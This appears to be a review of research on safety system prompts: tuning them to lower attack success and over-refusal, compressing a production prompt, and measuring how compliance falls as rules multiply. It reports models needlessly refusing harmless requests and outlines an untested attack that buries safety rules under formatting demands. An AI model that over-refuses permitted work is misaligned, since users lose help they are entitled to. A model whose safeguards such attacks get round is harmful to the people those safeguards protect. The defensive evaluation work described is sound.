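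The comparison doesn't show that length caused the extra refusals. The long instruction also has more rules about harm and an explicit preference for refusing when principles conflict, and a short text with the same preference might have led to extra refusals too. The harmless requests are also harder than most real ones. One asks for an email that prompts a user for their login credentials, which a cautious person might well decline to write.

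### Four ways to change the prompt

Dherin and colleagues applied the loss in four ways. "Soft" adjusts every embedding of the instruction, as DRO does. The other three leave the instruction unchanged and add something after it. "Mixed" adds ten learned embeddings, "Hard GCG" adds ten real tokens, and "HardR" adds 26 real tokens with a penalty for text to which the model assigns low probability. They ran each with 16 values of ρ, and also ran DRO on the same data with a similar weight added. The table shows one of the best candidates from each method, all starting from the short instruction.

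| Method | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Candidates better than the original on both test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 13.81% | 19.59% | – |
| Soft | 9.95% | 15.55% | 10 of 11 |
| Mixed | 9.13% | 20.92% | 0 of 10 |
| Hard GCG | 11.00% | 16.00% | 10 of 11 |
| HardR | 10.85% | 18.77% | 31 of 65 |
| DRO | 8.92% | 10.66% | 88 of 137 |

Changing the weight ρ had roughly the effect the theory predicts. When ρ was 5 or less, attack success fell below 2% and over-refusal rose above 50%, while at 1,000 or more both rates stayed near those of the original instruction.

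DRO has the best result in the table, beating Soft on both rates. Dherin and colleagues argue that their own method is more reliable, because 91% of its promising candidates beat the original on the test requests, compared with 64% for DRO. But a deployer needs only one good prompt and can discard candidates that fail a held-out test, so the quality of the best candidate matters more than the share that pass. DRO's drawbacks are that someone has to fit the regression first and that it behaved erratically at extreme values of ρ.

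Only HardR is designed to produce readable text, and its output is barely readable. Its best suffix opens with "Do not respond to a request that involves I'm sorry to learn about". Some HardR suffixes also contain the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next, which don't belong in a system prompt. Hard GCG's suffixes are gibberish; one begins "drugs love lensing Christopher interrelated stakeholders". A reviewer couldn't tell what such text instructs the model to do, or predict how the model would behave on an unusual request.

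HardR began with a clear sentence telling the model to consider the intent behind a request and decline anything harmful. On the requests used for choosing candidates, adding that sentence unchanged cut attack success from 15.58% to 11.83% but raised over-refusal from 18.80% to 24.77%. The garbled version seems to keep most of the protection without the extra refusals, though Dherin and colleagues measured it on the other set of requests.

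### How far the gains hold

The gains from the short instruction are small for a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The published confidence intervals cover only the variation between repeated replies to the same requests, so they are too narrow for a deployer who cares about new requests. Even by those intervals, none of the 65 HardR candidates improved significantly on both rates. One of the 31 that beat the original came from a run with ρ set to zero, where the loss did not discourage refusing harmless requests. Picking the best candidates by their test scores also brings back selection bias.

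The long instruction left more room for improvement. One HardR suffix lowered its over-refusal rate from 44.56% to 31.38% and barely changed the attack success rate (4.60% to 4.34%). But six of the eight candidates from the Soft method, which adjusted all of the instruction's roughly 380 embeddings, raised the refusal rate on harmless test requests by 17 to 45 percentage points, although all eight had looked like improvements during the search. With Hard GCG, 15 of 18 candidates had a higher attack success rate than the original instruction.

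Dherin and colleagues then tested the candidates for the short instruction on other benchmarks. On AdvBench, 71 of the 97 candidates had a lower attack success rate than the original. On XSTest, whose harmless requests sound dangerous, only six of the 97 improved both rates, and every Soft and Mixed candidate increased refusals of harmless requests. A prompt tuned on one collection of borderline requests may therefore cause more needless refusals on another.

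They also repeated the experiments on Gemma 3 4B, which had an attack success rate of 2.40% and an over-refusal rate of 26.10% with the short instruction. The rates they give for that model without any instruction match the 1B model's to the second decimal place. This is probably a copying error, so the instruction's benefit on the larger model is unknown.

All of these searches need access to the model's internal numbers. A deployer who uses a model through an API can't run them or install a soft prompt. The deployer could paste real-token suffixes found on an open-weight model into another model's system prompt, but none of these experiments tested that.

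### Applying the prompt only to risky requests

Another way to avoid needless refusals is to leave out the safety prompt when a request looks harmless. *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier on the model's hidden states to estimate the probability that a request is safe. If the probability is above 0.95, the model answers with no safety prompt. Otherwise, the system adds 20 learned embeddings after the request. Fifteen are the same for every risky request, and the other five are a blend that depends on which of four risks the classifier detects: cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations or violence.

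On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, HiRoute raised the average share of safe responses on three benchmarks from 53.2% to 93.2%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.2% to 2.5%. DRO reached 90.7% for safety but refused 18.0% of the harmless requests, far above the 2.0% average that Zheng and colleagues reported. Their average was probably lower because their harmless questions were "how to" questions that don't sound dangerous.

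Chen and colleagues also varied how they divided the 20 embeddings. A judge model scored how helpful the safe responses were, for example whether they offered a lawful alternative.

| Shared embeddings | Risk-specific embeddings | Safe responses | Helpfulness of safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | 85.5% | 7.5 |
| 15 | 5 | 93.2% | 7.4 |
| 19 | 1 | 93.7% | 6.7 |

The general part of the prompt did the most to prevent harm, and the specific part made the safe answers more useful. These lengths count learned embeddings, so they don't show how many words a written prompt should have.

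The classifier is the easiest part for a deployer to copy, by adding written safety instructions only to requests that it flags. But a harmful request that it misses gets no extra protection. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.50, so that more requests skipped the safety prompt, safe responses on JailbreakBench fell from 95.0% to 82.0%.

### Shortening a production prompt

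Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026), engineers at the delivery company DoorDash, edited an assistant's instructions to shorten them and tested the result in *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*. The assistant answers merchants' questions about sales, refunds and payouts. Its full instructions had 36,336 tokens and consisted of a system prompt, ten sets of topic-specific instructions ("skills") and tool descriptions. The rules concern business rather than safety, but a rewrite could damage a safety rule in the same way.

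They first needed regression tests, which check that something that worked before a change still works after it. Live data makes this difficult, because the correct answer to a question about sales changes every day. Their test system therefore fixes the date or replays saved data. If a task changes a record, the system checks the record itself rather than what the assistant wrote about it. A person reviewed every test before it went into the set.

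An optimiser called GEPA then proposed edits, using failures on 302 training tasks. It could edit the whole text at once, which matters when two sections repeat each other. Each new version received this score:

- zero, if it broke a mandatory rule;
- otherwise, its mean score on 99 validation tasks minus 0.000001 × tokens / 99.

The length penalty is deliberately tiny. Cutting 2,769 tokens adds about 0.00003 to the score, while failing one more task subtracts about 0.01, so length affects which prompt scores higher only when they are practically tied on correctness. A separate check rejected any version whose average score on any one skill fell by more than 0.02.

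In the published example, the optimiser merged "NEVER output text lists" with a later rule against tables and plain text lists. It also cut a two-item overview to one sentence. Vashisht and colleagues call this lossless, but the new overview omits the bracketed note that refunds include dispute refunds and adjustment credits. The omission is probably harmless here, but in a safety rule, a note like that might be the only text that defines the rule's scope.

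They ran the search separately for three models and tested each winner on 196 held-out tasks.

| Model | Tokens after editing | Reduction | Change in mean score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33,567 | 7.6% | +0.118 (0.073 to 0.164) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34,380 | 5.4% | +0.016 (−0.001 to 0.035) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35,077 | 3.5% | +0.006 (−0.007 to 0.021) |

At $8 per million input tokens, the largest reduction would save at most $22,000 over a million requests. The actual savings would be lower because the assistant loads only the skills it needs for each turn. These savings are modest for a prompt of this size, which suggests that either little of the text was redundant or the search was conservative.

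The improvement for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is large, but it doesn't show that the model works better with less text. GEPA edits the prompt in response to failed tasks, so the improvement may have come from correcting bad instructions. Testing a prompt with the same corrections but no shortening would have separated the two explanations.

### A rule that disappeared

During the search, one version lost a passage that told the assistant to include a store's ID in questions about that store, to leave it out of questions about the whole business, and never to use the business's ID in place of a store's.

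The check for losses on individual skills rejected that version. A later version inherited the deletion but passed the check, because this time the batch of tasks didn't involve the rule. It also passed a second check, which searched the whole prompt for the text of each rule, because the same instruction appeared earlier in the sales skill. Only a wider test of that skill, outside the normal procedure, showed that its score had fallen from 0.90 to zero.

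Two copies of a rule are therefore not always interchangeable, even if they look redundant. The remaining copy was evidently in a place or context where the model didn't act on it. Searching for the rule's wording can't detect this, and neither can comparing the old and new prompts line by line.

Vashisht and colleagues say that their check on mandatory rules closes the gap, because it runs on every version and tests whether the model actually obeys the rules. The design is sensible, but they don't report deleting rules on purpose to see whether the check detects the deletions, which would be the obvious way to confirm that it works.

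### Why a damaged safety rule can pass

The store rule applied to common questions, so any broad enough test would have revealed the damage. But many safety rules matter only in rare conversations. If a rule affects one request in a thousand, a random sample of 196 test requests has an 82% chance of including none that involve it, in which case deleting the rule would not change the score.

Even if one test involves the rule, an average can hide the failure. One complete failure in 196 tasks lowers the mean by 0.005, which is well within the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol in the table above. The optimiser makes such losses more likely than chance would, because it is rewarded for removing text and is not penalised for removing a rule that no test covers. Vashisht and colleagues give this as their reason for treating a broken mandatory rule as an automatic failure.

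Partial damage is even harder to find. Suppose a rule worked every time before a rewrite but works only 95% of the time afterward. A single test will probably pass, and it takes 59 independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a rule against serious harm, a 5% failure rate might be unacceptable.

The model's training can also hide damage to a rule. If the model would refuse a request without the rule, it passes the test even when the rule no longer works. Testing with the requests that justified adding the rule avoids this problem, so a deployer should keep those requests for as long as the rule stays in the prompt. Greedy selection produces such requests because it measures what each added instruction changes.

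Shortening can also make a rule too broad. The passage in Anthropic's prompt about over-the-counter medicine applies only when a person explicitly says that the medicine is for a child. If an editor cut "explicitly" to save words, the model could become cautious with any parent who asks about a painkiller. Testing only harmful requests would never reveal this. Tests of a conditional rule need to include harmless requests that fall just outside the condition as well as requests that meet it.

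Before shortening a prompt, a deployer can check the tests by deleting each safety rule in turn and seeing whether any test fails. If no test fails, either the rule has no effect or the tests don't cover it, and the result doesn't show which. Until someone writes a test that can distinguish the two, it is safer to leave that rule's wording alone and shorten other parts of the prompt.

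## How compliance falls as instructions are added

A safety rule can stop working even if nobody rewords it, because models tend to follow each rule less reliably as the list grows. A long list would be hard to obey in full even without that decline. If failures are independent, joint compliance is the product of the compliance rates for the individual rules:

joint compliance = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

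Here p₁ is the probability that the model obeys rule 1, and so on up to rule n.

| Compliance with each rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Small improvements in per-instruction compliance can greatly increase the number of instructions a model can follow together. If the failure rate per instruction falls to a tenth, the model can handle about ten times as many instructions with the same chance of following them all.

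The formula is inaccurate when failures are not independent. Suppose a model obeys each of ten rules 95% of the time. If all its failures fall on the same responses, joint compliance is 95%. This could happen if the model occasionally runs out of space and returns nothing. If no two failures fall on the same response, joint compliance is only 50%. Conflicting rules bring joint compliance closer to 50%. For example, a model that obeys a 50-word limit is more likely to break a rule that it must explain every risk.

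A second mistake is to calculate with each rule's compliance rate when tested alone. The correct input to the formula is the rule's rate with all the other rules in the prompt, which can be far lower.

### Predicting joint compliance with up to ten rules

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured the effect of this second mistake. They added one to ten compatible instructions to each of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. The instructions covered keywords, length, punctuation and similar features that a program could check. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all of which are now old.

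For six of the models, the researchers compared ways to predict how often a model follows all its instructions at once. With ten instructions, multiplying together each instruction's compliance rate when given alone produced an average error of 34 percentage points. Using each instruction's rate when given with the other nine reduced the error to 2 points. Failures were therefore close to independent once the researchers accounted for the decline in each instruction's own rate.

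That decline can be severe. In a similar test on programming, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when this was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. The other rules may have made long lines more likely, since one required a licence notice and another required explanatory comments. Harada and colleagues had excluded conflicting rules, but rules that can be obeyed together can still make each other harder to follow.

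Larger samples of instructions show the same decline on average. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), per-instruction compliance fell from 88% with two instructions to 66% with ten for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and from 56% to 39% for the weaker Mixtral-8x7B.

A deployer can estimate joint compliance without testing every combination of rules. Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic curve that uses only the number of instructions, n:

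joint compliance = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − bn))

The constants a and b come from each model's test results. About 500 responses, 50 for each number of instructions, were enough for a stable estimate. But the curve is less reliable beyond the range of the data. Its prediction for ten instructions was wrong by 3 points on average when the researchers fitted it to results for up to nine, and by 15 points when they fitted it to results for up to five.

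Harada and colleagues also found that a lenient judge can hide most of the decline. According to a program's checks, 21% of responses followed all ten instructions, but according to GPT-4o as the judge, 66% did.

### Hundreds of keywords

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much longer lists with a benchmark called IFScale. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words, such as "accountability". Each word counted as one instruction, and a program checked whether the report contained it. They ran every list length five times.

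When the list had 500 words, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included about 68% of them. This figure is per-instruction compliance, and no model came close to including all 500. The table shows the share of words that five models included, with the approximate number in brackets.

| Model | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% (50) | 98.4% (98) | 84.8% (212) | 68.9% (345) |
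| o3, high reasoning effort | 99.6% (50) | 98.2% (98) | 97.8% (245) | 62.8% (314) |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8% (49) | 95.4% (95) | 74.0% (185) | 48.9% (245) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.0% (39) | 43.4% (43) | 16.6% (42) | 8.5% (43) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.4% (27) | 27.2% (27) | 9.3% (23) | 6.7% (34) |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed near 100% compliance up to at least 150 words and then fell. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined fairly steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fell steeply at first and then levelled off at a low rate, a pattern the researchers call exponential decay.

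However, judging by the numbers in brackets, the steep falls may come partly from how much these models write, and not only from how many instructions they can follow. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 words whether the list had 50 or 500, so its share fell mainly because the list grew. It also took between 9 and 12 seconds in every case, which suggests that its reports stayed about the same length.

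The researchers divided the errors into omissions, where a word was missing, and modifications, where the report had a related form such as "accountable" for "accountability". As the lists grew, most errors were omissions. With 500 words, Llama 4 Scout made about 35 omissions for every modification. If the same pattern holds for other rules, a deployer can expect an overloaded model to ignore a rule completely more often than to follow it imperfectly.

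IFScale's scores also leave out some failures. When a model refused, listed the words without writing a report, or wrote something incoherent, the researchers ran the request again. A deployed product would have shown the failed response to a user.

### A vendor's rerun on newer models

*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a May 2026 rerun of IFScale by Arize, which sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI applications. Arize first repeated the original test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results were within 3 points of the published ones for short lists and within about 10 points for lists of 500 words.

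The newer models included 100% of the words in 500-word lists, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well up to 5,000, but on longer lists it often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words in a list of 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and omitted nearly half of them at 2,000.

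Arize claims a tenfold improvement in the number of instructions a list can hold before models start to miss some, from 200 to 300 in 2025 to about 2,000 in 2026. Successful replication of the older results makes a real improvement likely, and Arize has released its code and data. But the estimate is rough, because Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, including trial runs. It has not yet published a formal paper. Arize also removed words such as "anthrax" because some combinations made Claude Opus 4.7 refuse, so Claude's curve excludes refusals of this kind, which a real prompt could cause.

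Arize concludes that developers can now put very long, detailed instructions in a single file, but acknowledges that this extrapolates from keywords to other instructions. Independent tests of current models give good reason to doubt the extrapolation. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models. Each model received 10 to 160 rules of several kinds, including word counts, forbidden words and exact opening text. No model produced a response that followed every rule when given 80 or more.

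This result is consistent with Arize's because the two tests score compliance differently. A model that obeyed each of 80 rules 93% of the time would follow all 80 in only about one of every 330 responses, and Eliav had 160 responses from each model at each list length. The models may have followed most of the rules. But Eliav's test doesn't confirm the tenfold improvement, since it didn't repeat the keyword task.

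### Up to twelve rules of different kinds

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) found much lower limits with a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Vasileva gave 15 models requests with one to twelve rules, drawn from 36 types. A request might require exactly three paragraphs, specify the length of every word and forbid the letter "e". A program removed impossible combinations and checked every answer.

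Average per-instruction compliance followed a simple curve:

per-instruction compliance with k rules ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added rule reduced the average share of rules obeyed to about 92% of its previous value. With eight rules, the models obeyed 41% of the rules on average, but obeyed all eight in only 5.7% of responses. GPT-5.5 did best, and the share of its responses that obeyed every rule first fell below 50% with seven rules. For 12 of the 15 models, that share fell below 50% with three or fewer.

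Vasileva concludes that reliable compliance breaks down beyond five or six simultaneous rules. Her standard for "reliable" is lenient, requiring only that the model obey all the rules together at least half the time. She estimates that most of the models could handle only one or two rules with 90% joint compliance.

The rules were also unusually hard. Even with a single rule, the models succeeded only about 71% of the time. Some rules required the word count to be divisible by a certain number, or a sentence to state its own length correctly. Few products have instructions like these, so a deployer shouldn't treat six rules as a general limit.

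Compliance with structural rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, fell from its initial level twice as fast as compliance with rules about particular words or letters. It generally fell fastest for rules that require the model to keep track of something throughout the answer. Models often narrowly missed these, for example by writing 48 words instead of 50, which still counts as a failure. In contrast, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time across the whole test and included required words 80% of the time.

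The ranking of rule types is less certain than the overall decline in compliance. In an earlier version with 30 rule types and 14 models, Vasileva found that compliance fell fastest for rules about relations between items, at 2.4 times the rate for rules about words. The limit of five or six rules was the same in both versions.

#### How independent the failures were

To test whether rules fail independently, Vasileva calculated the correlation φ between the failures of each pair of rules, which is 0 when two rules fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. The average was 0.067. The highest values, around 0.5, came from pairs of rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences also fails a rule about the first letter of each sentence.

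Even weak correlations between failures can noticeably raise the chance that a model obeys every rule, because they add up over many pairs of rules. Suppose a model obeys each of eight rules 90% of the time. The chance that it obeys all eight is 43% if the failures are independent. If every pair of rules has a correlation of 0.067, the chance is about 51% under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial).

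The product formula doesn't work on averages across models. Raising the average per-instruction compliance of 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the observed joint compliance of 5.7%. Much of the gap comes from averaging strong and weak models together. If one model obeyed each of eight rules 90% of the time, independently, and another obeyed none, their average per-instruction compliance would be 45%, but their average joint compliance would be about 22%. A deployer should therefore apply the formula only to measurements from the model being deployed.

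Some models also failed in ways that affected every rule at once. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on feasible requests were refusals. Other models reached their output limit while still reasoning. When Vasileva raised Claude Opus 4.7's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model rose from tenth place to second. Part of the apparent limit on how many rules models can follow therefore came from the output limit, which a deployer can change.

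#### Retries and planning

Vasileva also tested three possible remedies, each on three models. Telling the model to plan its answer first did not consistently help. Asking it to check and correct its answer let it handle at most one or two more rules, as did generating five answers and accepting any that passed.

The five attempts helped less than five independent attempts would have, because models tended to repeat the same mistake. If a model succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts should succeed 67% of the time. The measured gains were only about two fifths of those predicted by this calculation. Retries also need a program or judge that can recognise a compliant answer, and compliance is much harder to check for safety rules than for word counts.

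### The effect of order

Models sometimes follow rules near the start of a list more reliably than later ones. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate for the last third of the keywords by the rate for the first third. For most models, this ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 keywords. With only 100 keywords, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was already more than three times as high for the last third as for the first. With 300 keywords or more, most ratios fell to between 1 and 1.5, because the models missed many words throughout the list.

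On short lists, order seems to matter less. Vasileva shuffled her lists of up to twelve rules and found almost no relationship between a rule's position and its chance of being followed. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the model determined whether early or late items did better. GPT-4 included more of the early words in a list, whereas Llama 3 8B included more of the late ones. Another study in the review found that models did best when the hardest rules came first.

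The effect of putting rules in the system prompt rather than the user's message is just as unpredictable. With 160 rules, Eliav found that it improved compliance in two of the five models, reduced it in two and made no difference in the other. Putting the most important safety rules first is a reasonable default because it takes no extra work, but a deployer with a long list should test the reverse order too.

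### Rules that accumulate over a conversation

The tests described so far all used a single response, but compliance can also fall during a conversation even when the rules stay the same. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with rules taken from real users, such as "All responses must be snarky". They tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A response counted as successful only if it obeyed every rule in force at that turn.

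| Rules | Average fall in success from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One rule from the start | 26% |
| Three rules from the start | 38% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% |

Part of the 63% fall occurred because the first response had to obey one rule and the last had to obey three. A fairer comparison keeps the number of active rules the same. With all three rules in force, success was lower when users had added them gradually than when they had given all three at the start. When a new rule replaced the old one, success returned to its initial level and then often declined faster than before.

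The judge, GPT-oss-120B, understated compliance. In a separate check, it marked only 88% of the answers that obeyed a rule as compliant. If its mistakes are independent, a model that always obeyed its rules would score only 69% with three rules. These mistakes affect the level of the scores more than the fall during a conversation, since the same judge scored every turn.

Some of the decline may also have occurred because the researchers removed a conversation's earliest messages, which could include the rules, when it became too long for the model. That can't explain the result for the random mixture, where the active rules always came from the previous 15 turns. All these rules were in user messages. A system prompt normally stays in the model's input, so models may follow its rules more reliably in a long conversation.

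Repeating the rules may also help. Kutomanov describes an experiment with conversations of up to 20 turns in which repeating every requirement at the end of the input raised average compliance by 22 points. A deployer could repeat the few most important safety rules this way, which would add some tokens to every request.

### Why the limits differ so much

The limits in these studies range from one rule to several thousand. Arize and Vasileva tested four of the same models, which makes the contrast clearer.

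| Model | Keywords included (Arize) | Number of mixed rules at which joint compliance fell below 50% (Vasileva) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% of 5,000 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of 5,000 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nearly all, up to 5,000 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Just over half of 2,000 | 3 |

Scoring explains part of the difference. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 keywords is missing 50, so it would fail completely under Vasileva's joint score.

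Much of the remaining difference comes from the type of rule. If GPT-5.5 includes each keyword 99% of the time, it would include all seven about 93% of the time, but it obeyed seven of Vasileva's rules together less than half the time. A model can add a missing keyword almost anywhere without affecting the others, but changing one sentence can break rules on word count, sentence length and spelling at once.

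How often the rules apply also affects how many a model can follow. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, a meaningless text and a list of words to replace with other words. The model could handle 37 or 38 replacement rules with 95% of the replacements correct. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19.

Tests with more realistic instructions also give mixed results. According to Kutomanov's review, the best model on AgentIF, which uses instructions from real AI agents, fully obeyed fewer than 30% of them. On AdvancedIF, where experts wrote the conversations and up to 20 criteria for each, GPT-5 met every criterion in about 78% of conversations. Deployers can't get a maximum number of rules from any of these benchmarks, so they have to measure how well their own model follows their product's rules, especially since none of the benchmarks includes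 newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### From format rules to safety rules

Most of these experiments used rules that applied to every response. Many safety instructions apply only to a few requests. Suppose a prompt has 30 safety rules, each relevant to 1% of requests, and the model obeys a rule 95% of the time when it is relevant. If relevance and failures are independent, the share of responses that break no rule is:

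(1 − 0.01 × 0.05)³⁰ ≈ 98.5%

If all 30 rules applied to every response, the model would follow all of them in only 21% of responses. The keyword and formatting curves therefore overstate how often a long list of rarely relevant rules would fail in ordinary use.

But a model with a high average score can still fail in serious ways. In a million requests, each of the 30 rules would be relevant 10,000 times, and the model would break it 500 times. For safety, it is more useful to measure how often the model obeys a rule when the rule is relevant.

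It is also unclear how much an irrelevant rule interferes with a relevant one. A keyword test can't measure this, because every keyword is relevant. Kutomanov's replacement test suggests that rules interfere less when they apply less often, though it used one old model and a very artificial task. Mu and colleagues' stress test used if-then rules, which are closer in form to many safety instructions, and compliance approached zero as they added more. But the user messages were designed to trigger those rules, and the rules required particular words that served no other purpose in the response.

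Safety rules often ask for something that training already encourages. Canaverde and colleagues removed such rules from their pool because they wanted only rules that models usually break unless told to follow them. If a model refuses 90% of requests for help with a bomb without any instruction, and 98% with a rule against it, then it will still refuse 90% when it ignores the rule completely. This 8-point fall may look small next to the keyword curves, but the rule has lost its entire effect and harmful answers have increased fivefold, from 2% to 10%. Deployers can notice this only if they know how often the model refuses without the rule.

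The same issue makes the results for prohibitions less reassuring. Models rarely used a forbidden word even when they had many other rules to follow, and Kutomanov's review includes a 2026 study in which compliance with prohibitions hardly fell when the model had a second task. But a randomly chosen word would seldom appear even if it weren't forbidden, so a model could ignore the rule and still pass. A model is less likely to comply with a safety rule by chance, because a harmful request asks directly for what the rule forbids.

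Some safety instructions resemble the rules in these benchmarks because they apply all the time or throughout an answer. Examples include adding a medical disclaimer to every answer, citing a source for every claim, and keeping crisis advice within a fixed format. Compliance with these rules is more likely to fall as the list grows, and the rules can also make each other harder to follow. Rules that forbid different kinds of harmful content are easier to combine, since one refusal can satisfy all of them. A model that refuses too much can therefore score very well on joint compliance with prohibitions, so a deployer should report that score together with the over-refusal rate.

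Vasileva suggests that an attacker could fill a request with difficult formatting rules so that the model stops following its safety instructions, but she didn't test this. A deployer can test it by adding difficult formatting rules to harmful requests and checking whether the attack success rate rises.

A deployer can test directly whether a long list weakens a particular safety rule by placing the rule in lists of, say, 1, 5, 20 and 50 instructions and using the same harmful requests each time. For each list, the deployer measures the attack success rate with and without the rule. If the difference shrinks as the list grows, the rule is losing its effect. If the difference stays the same, the decline that researchers measured with keyword and word-count instructions is no reason to shorten the list to protect that rule.

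## Whether length, number or conflict does the harm

A long list of rules can also make a model worse at the user's task, even when the model obeys the rules. The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is length, cutting any text will help, including examples and product descriptions. If it is the number of rules, the deployer needs to delete rules but can keep the other text. If it is conflict between rules, rewriting one sentence may be enough, even in a prompt with thirty rules. Most studies can't separate these causes, because adding rules also makes a prompt longer and conflicts more likely.

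### A design that separates the causes

A deployer can separate them by running the same ordinary requests with four versions of a system prompt:

| Version | Text added to the basic prompt | Compare with | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | – | – |
| B | 600 tokens of neutral prose | A | Length |
| C | 20 compatible rules, 600 tokens in total | B | Having rules to follow |
| D | The same rules, with a few changed so that they conflict | C | Conflict |

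Suppose the model completes 90% of the tasks with version A, 89% with B, 85% with C and 70% with D. Length then lowers the completion rate by one percentage point, the rules by four and the conflicts by 15. Shortening this prompt without resolving the conflicts would achieve very little.

The rules must allow every request, or a correct refusal will count as a failed task. The conflicting version should change as few words as possible. For example, if one rule limits answers to 100 words, a rule to mention the delivery date could become a rule to write at least 200 words. To study the number of rules at a fixed length, the deployer can replace neutral prose with 5 rules in one version, 10 in the next and 20 in the last. Running version A with several equivalent wordings shows how much the score varies with wording alone.

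Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, use part of this design in a small experiment on open-weight models. They put 2 to 12 instructions in one message and, at each count, vary how many conflict while keeping the length fixed.

### Neutral padding

Padding can cause failures if it is strange enough. *VeriWorld* (2026), a benchmark of spatial tasks in simulated 3D environments, includes a test that adds 750 words to the prompt. Coherent prose on unrelated subjects changed the result of at most one episode in about 20 for each of six models. Repeated filler text had no effect on five of the models but cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 100% to 35%. Both kinds of padding came with the same reduced number of rounds, and Claude succeeded every time with the prose, so having fewer rounds can't explain the fall.

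The result for ordinary prose is reassuring, especially as the test included Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, another 2026 model. A researcher who had tried only the repeated filler might have concluded that Claude can't handle long prompts. However, the task was probably too easy to reveal a small loss from ordinary prose, because five of the six models succeeded in every episode without padding.

Padding has also helped rule out length as the main cause of errors on multiple-choice questions with many options. Models do worse as the number of options approaches 100, but the added options also make the prompt much longer. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that performance stayed largely stable when the researchers added irrelevant text and kept the options the same. The large losses therefore came mainly from the extra options, although some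 models were sensitive to particular kinds of padding.

Much longer inputs can reduce accuracy. Kutomanov's review describes a test in which models had to find a fact that shared no wording with the question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. That model is old and few system prompts are so long, but a 750-word test can't show that any amount of text is harmless.

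### Adding constraints that the answer already met

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested whether constraints can spoil an answer that the model would otherwise get right. They call their measure SUSTAINSCORE and compute it as follows:

1. Give the model a problem without constraints, and keep the problem only if the model solves it.
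2. Derive five constraints from the correct answer, one each on length, keywords, method, style and structure. Scripts extract details such as the number of sentences, and another model, Qwen3-32B, describes the method, style and structure.
3. Add the five constraints to the problem in random order and run the model again.
4. Calculate the share of the kept problems that the model still solves.

SUSTAINSCORE = problems solved both without and with constraints / problems solved without constraints

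The constraints shouldn't make the problem unsolvable, because the model's first answer already satisfied them. In a manual check, 195 of 200 constraints matched the original answer.

They tested 21 models on 1,000 maths problems, 1,200 questions that require combining several facts, and just over 300 programming problems. The table gives the SUSTAINSCORE for six of the models.

| Model | Maths | Multi-step questions | Programming | Average |
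|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.9% | 78.9% | 61.2% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.3% | 65.6% | 61.6% | 64.1% |

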